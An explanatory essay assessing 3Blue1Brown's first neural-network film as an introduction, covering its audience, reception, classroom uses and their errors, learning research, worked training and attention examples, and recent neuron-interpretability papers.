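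The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, has firmer tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Using only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy comparison. They also conclude that most neurons have a single dominant role, though some have several. Cammarata is a co-author, and all five authors work at Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting AI models, so independent results matter here.

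One came from Anthropic's fellowship programme later in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 adds the word "John" for questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of a Gospel, so its effect is the same even though the topics seem unrelated. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

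Critics of Cammarata's essay doubt that it changes much. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts part of the argument. She agrees that superposition is unlikely in the neurons, because it would create too much interference there, but she still expects it in the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to.

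Even if most neurons have one job, a single answer can involve many of them. Tigges and colleagues found that their model needed only the most active 7.8% of the neurons in its chosen experts, or 320 out of 4,096, to keep its error within 2.9% of normal. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same error limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each piece of text fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Someone with a good description of every neuron in a large model could still have to combine thousands of those descriptions to explain one word of its output.

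## Deciding whether to use the film as a first introduction

Few viewers will ever plot a network's weights themselves, so their beliefs about the layers depend on which of Sanderson's films they watch and what a teacher adds.

### The audience

The film had 19 million views in June 2025, according to Upcarta, a site that collects links to online material. By April 2026 it had 22.9 million and was the channel's most-viewed video, according to *3Blue1Brown — But what is a neural network?* (2026), a company's notes on the film. That is nearly 400,000 new views a month for a film more than eight years old. vidIQ's *3Blue1Brown YouTube Channel Stats* (2025) lists 659.6 million views across the channel's 214 videos in June 2025, or about 3.1 million each, so the film had roughly six times the average.

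A film's view count can be higher or lower than the number of people who watched it. One commenter in HN Theater's *Hacker News Comments on But what is a neural network?* watched the third film first, went back to the other two and then watched the third again. A class of 200 watching on one screen counts as one view.

For a teacher, the number of people who go on to the second film matters more, because Sanderson corrects the edges-and-loops story only there, between 13:01 and 16:37. Comparing the films' YouTube view counts gives only a rough idea of that number, since neither count shows who watched to the end. Even careful viewers can confuse the two films. The company's notes praise Sanderson for ending the first film with the correction, but a few paragraphs later they correctly say that he leaves the question open there.

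### Reception

*Popular Mechanics* featured the film the day after its release under the headline "A Nitty-Gritty Explanation of How Neural Networks Really Work". The headline fits the film's account of the arithmetic better than its suggestion that the hidden layers detect edges and loops, which Sanderson took back ten days later.

On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, the film got 136 points and nine comments on its first day. One commenter summed up neural networks as "Linear regression." Another correctly replied that this was true only without a non-linear function like the sigmoid. jakcycsl (2017), in *3Blue1Brown Neural Network Video*, recommended the film to students on the forum of fast.ai, a deep learning course, and another member praised Sanderson. These early viewers already liked mathematics or were studying machine learning, so their approval is little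 evidence of how beginners would find it. The Aperiodical's *-e^iπ to Watch* (2023), an interview with Sanderson, still lists the film among the channel's recommended videos.

### How courses use it

In autumn 2025, CSE 163, a data programming course at the University of Washington, included a lesson built around the film. Students watch from 2:43 to 5:31 while their data loads, then from 5:32 to 13:26 while they train their own network, which has two hidden layers of 16 neurons, like the one in the film. They go from the idea to working code in a few minutes. But scikit-learn, the library they use, applies ReLU by default. So the students hear about the sigmoid but train with ReLU, and the clips end before Sanderson and Li discuss it.

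Next, the lesson plots weights from a different network, which has one hidden layer of 40 neurons, without discussing whether the pictures show edges. It then moves on to a convolutional network, whose small grids it describes as edge detectors. Students end up with a network that finds edges, without learning from the lesson that the film's network doesn't.

The test score needs care too. The lesson pools all 70,000 MNIST images and keeps a random fifth for testing, so one person's digits can be in both sets. The score then no longer measures how well the network reads strangers' handwriting. These lines keep the original split and bring back the sigmoid:

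```
mlp = MLPClassifier(hidden_layer_sizes=(16, 16), activation="logistic", max_iter=50)
mlp.fit(X[:60000], y[:60000])
mlp.score(X[60000:], y[60000:])
```

Simon Fraser University uses a more traditional worksheet of 16 questions about 3Blue1Brown's film. Most test recall, and none covers whether the trained layers really find edges. One answer, based on the film, is that long short-term memory networks are best for speech recognition, but transformers have largely replaced them for that task.

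The exercise at the end is better, because its answer isn't in the film. Students count the parts of a network that reads digits and upper- and lower-case letters from images of 200 by 200 pixels. It has two hidden layers of 25 neurons and 62 outputs. The weights come to

40,000 × 25 + 25 × 25 + 25 × 62 = 1,002,175

and 99.8% of them connect to pixels. The answer key then adds 62 and 50 and gets 113 biases instead of 112.

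Two other mistakes in the key could do more harm. It gives the sigmoid's range as −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. It also says that a neuron with a high bias needs a high input to become active, which is backwards. The line neuron from the hand calculation has a bias of −3 and needs a weighted sum above 3 to pass an activation of 0.5. With a bias of +3, its activation would be 0.95 for a blank image. This mistake is easy to make because Sanderson says the bias tells you how high the weighted sum must be, but the number in the formula is the negative of that threshold.

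Courses differ on whether to show the film's ending. Wellesley College stops the film at 16:26 but assigns enough of the second film to include the correction about edges. WestGrid's *What are neural networks & how do they learn?* tells students to keep watching past the acknowledgements because ReLU comes at the very end. Students who watch the ending may need their teacher to add that the sigmoid is still common elsewhere in machine learning. A Hacker News commenter concluded from the film that hardly anyone uses the sigmoid any more, and thanked another user for the correction.

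BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*, from a course on AI alignment, also lists the first two films among its main resources. *Technical AI Safety*, a newer BlueDot course, doesn't mention them in its entry requirements and refers beginners to AI Foundations, BlueDot's two-hour course for people with no technical background beyond high school mathematics. One of that course's key takeaways is that a neural network "has its reward function optimised through gradient descent". Sanderson's second film is clearer about what gradient descent does, which is to change the weights and biases to reduce an error. Only some kinds of training involve a reward.

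MIT's *Week 0*, optional preparation for a reading group, uses chapters 1 to 6 of the series as its main resource and estimates about two hours for them. It calls a solid understanding of the playlist "fully sufficient" for explaining how networks are trained and describing a transformer's basic architecture. That seems fair for training, but describing the transformer also requires chapter 7, which covers the blocks that use the film's weighted sums again.

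### What viewers are likely to learn

No published study seems to have tested what people learn from this film. Research on similar material often measures something else. *From Passive Watching to Active Learning* (2024) tested people on a 28-minute lecture called "Introduction to Neural Networks" to find out whether an AI assistant helped them, not whether the lecture worked. *NeuroViz* (2026), which introduces an interactive tool that animates a network's training, aimed to test whether such a tool improves perceived interpretability, usability and trust. *Manim for STEM Education* (2025), which is about animations made with Sanderson's library, relies on viewers' likes and comments.

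Viewers' impressions are weak evidence of how much a video has taught them. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* (Kulgemeyer and Wittwer, 2022) reports an experiment in which 149 physics learners each watched one of two videos about force, matched for length and clarity. One video was correct, and the other taught common mistakes, such as the idea that a moving object stores force. Those who saw the misleading video had more misconceptions and less correct knowledge than the other group, but were equally sure that they had understood. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had expected the misleading video to be the more convincing one.

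The film is a milder case. Its calculation is correct, and Sanderson presents the edges-and-loops story as a hope. But a viewer who stops after the film has a satisfying account of the layers and has had no chance to test it. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer point out that people who only watch have little opportunity to notice what they haven't understood. Their checklist for explainer videos includes a summary, direct address and learning tasks. The film has the first two but sets no exercises.

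None of this is a reason to avoid video. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer also cite an experiment by Lloyd and Robertson in which explainer videos taught statistics better than printed material. According to research cited in *CNN Explainer* (2020), which introduces an interactive tool for learning about convolutional networks, animating an algorithm doesn't automatically improve learning, but it can help by leading people to predict the next step. One person who tried the tool found the moving window very helpful, while another said that convolution was hard to understand from animation alone.

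Comments on Hacker News give an idea of what the films leave unclear. Someone who had watched the series years earlier understood the comparison with finding the low point of a slope, but still couldn't write a training program: "how do I actually change the values"? For one neuron, the answer is short. With only the middle row lit, the line neuron's activation is 0.88. Suppose it should be 1. The error is (0.88 − 1)², or about 0.014. For the weight of a lit pixel, the error changes at a rate of

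2 × (0.88 − 1) × 0.105 × 1 ≈ −0.025

where 0.105 is the slope of the sigmoid at a sum of 2, and the final 1 is the pixel's brightness. The rate is negative, so raising the weight lowers the error. With a learning rate of 3, the weight goes up by 3 × 0.025, or 0.075. The other four lit pixels' weights and the bias go up by the same amount, while the weights of the dark pixels stay as they are. The sum rises from 2 to 2.45, the activation from 0.88 to 0.92, and the error falls to about 0.006. The commenter later added that the last of the 2017 films, *Backpropagation calculus*, was much closer to what they wanted. It extends this calculation to several layers.

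### What carries over to language models

Sanderson's claim that the plain network is a necessary step towards more powerful ones is close to the truth for one half of a transformer. The multilayer perceptron blocks in a language model perform a calculation like this one, apart from a rescaling step:

x′ = x + W₂ f(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is a long list of numbers that represents a token (a word or a piece of one), and f is a non-linear function such as GELU. Models that use SwiGLU have a third matrix, and some models leave out the biases. Anyone who can follow the film's formula can follow this one. The block adds its result to x instead of replacing it, and it uses the same weights for every token, while the film's network has separate weights for every pixel. The numbers can also be negative or much larger than 1, so picturing a neuron as a lamp between off and fully lit no longer helps.

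A language model's input and output will be less familiar to someone who has seen the film. The film's network takes exactly 784 numbers and gives ten separate scores. A language model takes text of varying length and gives every possible next token a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. To write an answer, it picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again. 3Blue1Brown's chapter *But what is a GPT?* (April 2024) covers the overall structure and the step that turns words into lists of numbers.

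The film's biggest omission for a viewer in 2026 is attention, the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens. With attention, how much each token counts depends on the text, whereas the film's network uses weights for each pixel that stay fixed after training.

Take the words "the river bank". From the list of numbers for "bank", the model calculates another list, called a query. It also calculates a key for every word. It then multiplies the query by each key, entry by entry, and adds up the results to get a score for each word. Suppose the scores, after scaling, are 0 for "the", 3 for "river" and 0 for "bank" itself. A function called softmax turns these into shares by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

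e⁰ = 1, e³ ≈ 20.1, e⁰ = 1

"River" gets about 91%, and the other two words get about 4.5% each. The model calculates a third list for each word, called its value. It mixes the three values in these proportions and adds the result to the numbers for "bank". In "the savings bank", the same trained weights would give a different mixture, so "bank" would end up with different numbers.

Sanderson explains this in *Visualizing Attention, a Transformer's Heart*, also from April 2024. *How might LLMs store facts*, from August, returns to the multilayer perceptron. The series has no chapter on the later training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant, so viewers need another source for that.

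### An order of viewing and exercises

This order suits someone who wants to understand the mathematics and then move on to language models. Someone who mainly wants to know what a chatbot does can start with the short *Large Language Models explained briefly* and watch the film afterwards.

1. Watch the whole film, but pause at 11:34 and count the weights and biases before Sanderson does. Then try Simon Fraser's larger network. Counting shows whether the viewer has understood which neurons connect to which.

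2. Work out the line neuron's activation for a blank image with a bias of −3, then with a bias of +3. The answers are 0.05 and 0.95. This prevents the mistake in Simon Fraser's answer key.

3. Watch *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* soon afterwards, at least to 16:37. Pause at 13:01 and sketch what a hidden neuron's weights should look like if it detects an edge. The sketch gives the viewer something to compare with the real pictures. A teacher who has time for only one film should tell the class that the trained network didn't learn to detect edges.

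4. Train the 16-and-16 network with the code above and draw its 16 weight pictures. Students can then check the correction against a network of their own.

5. Repeat the one-neuron training step with a target of 0 instead of 1. The weights should now go down, and by more than before, because the activation is further from its target. After that, the two films on backpropagation are worth the time for anyone who plans to write or study training code. Others can skip the second of them, which Wellesley also makes optional.

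6. Watch chapters 5, 6 and 7 in order. After chapter 6, change the score for "river" from 3 to 0 and work out the shares again. Each word now gets a third, although none of the trained weights has to change for this to happen, only the text.
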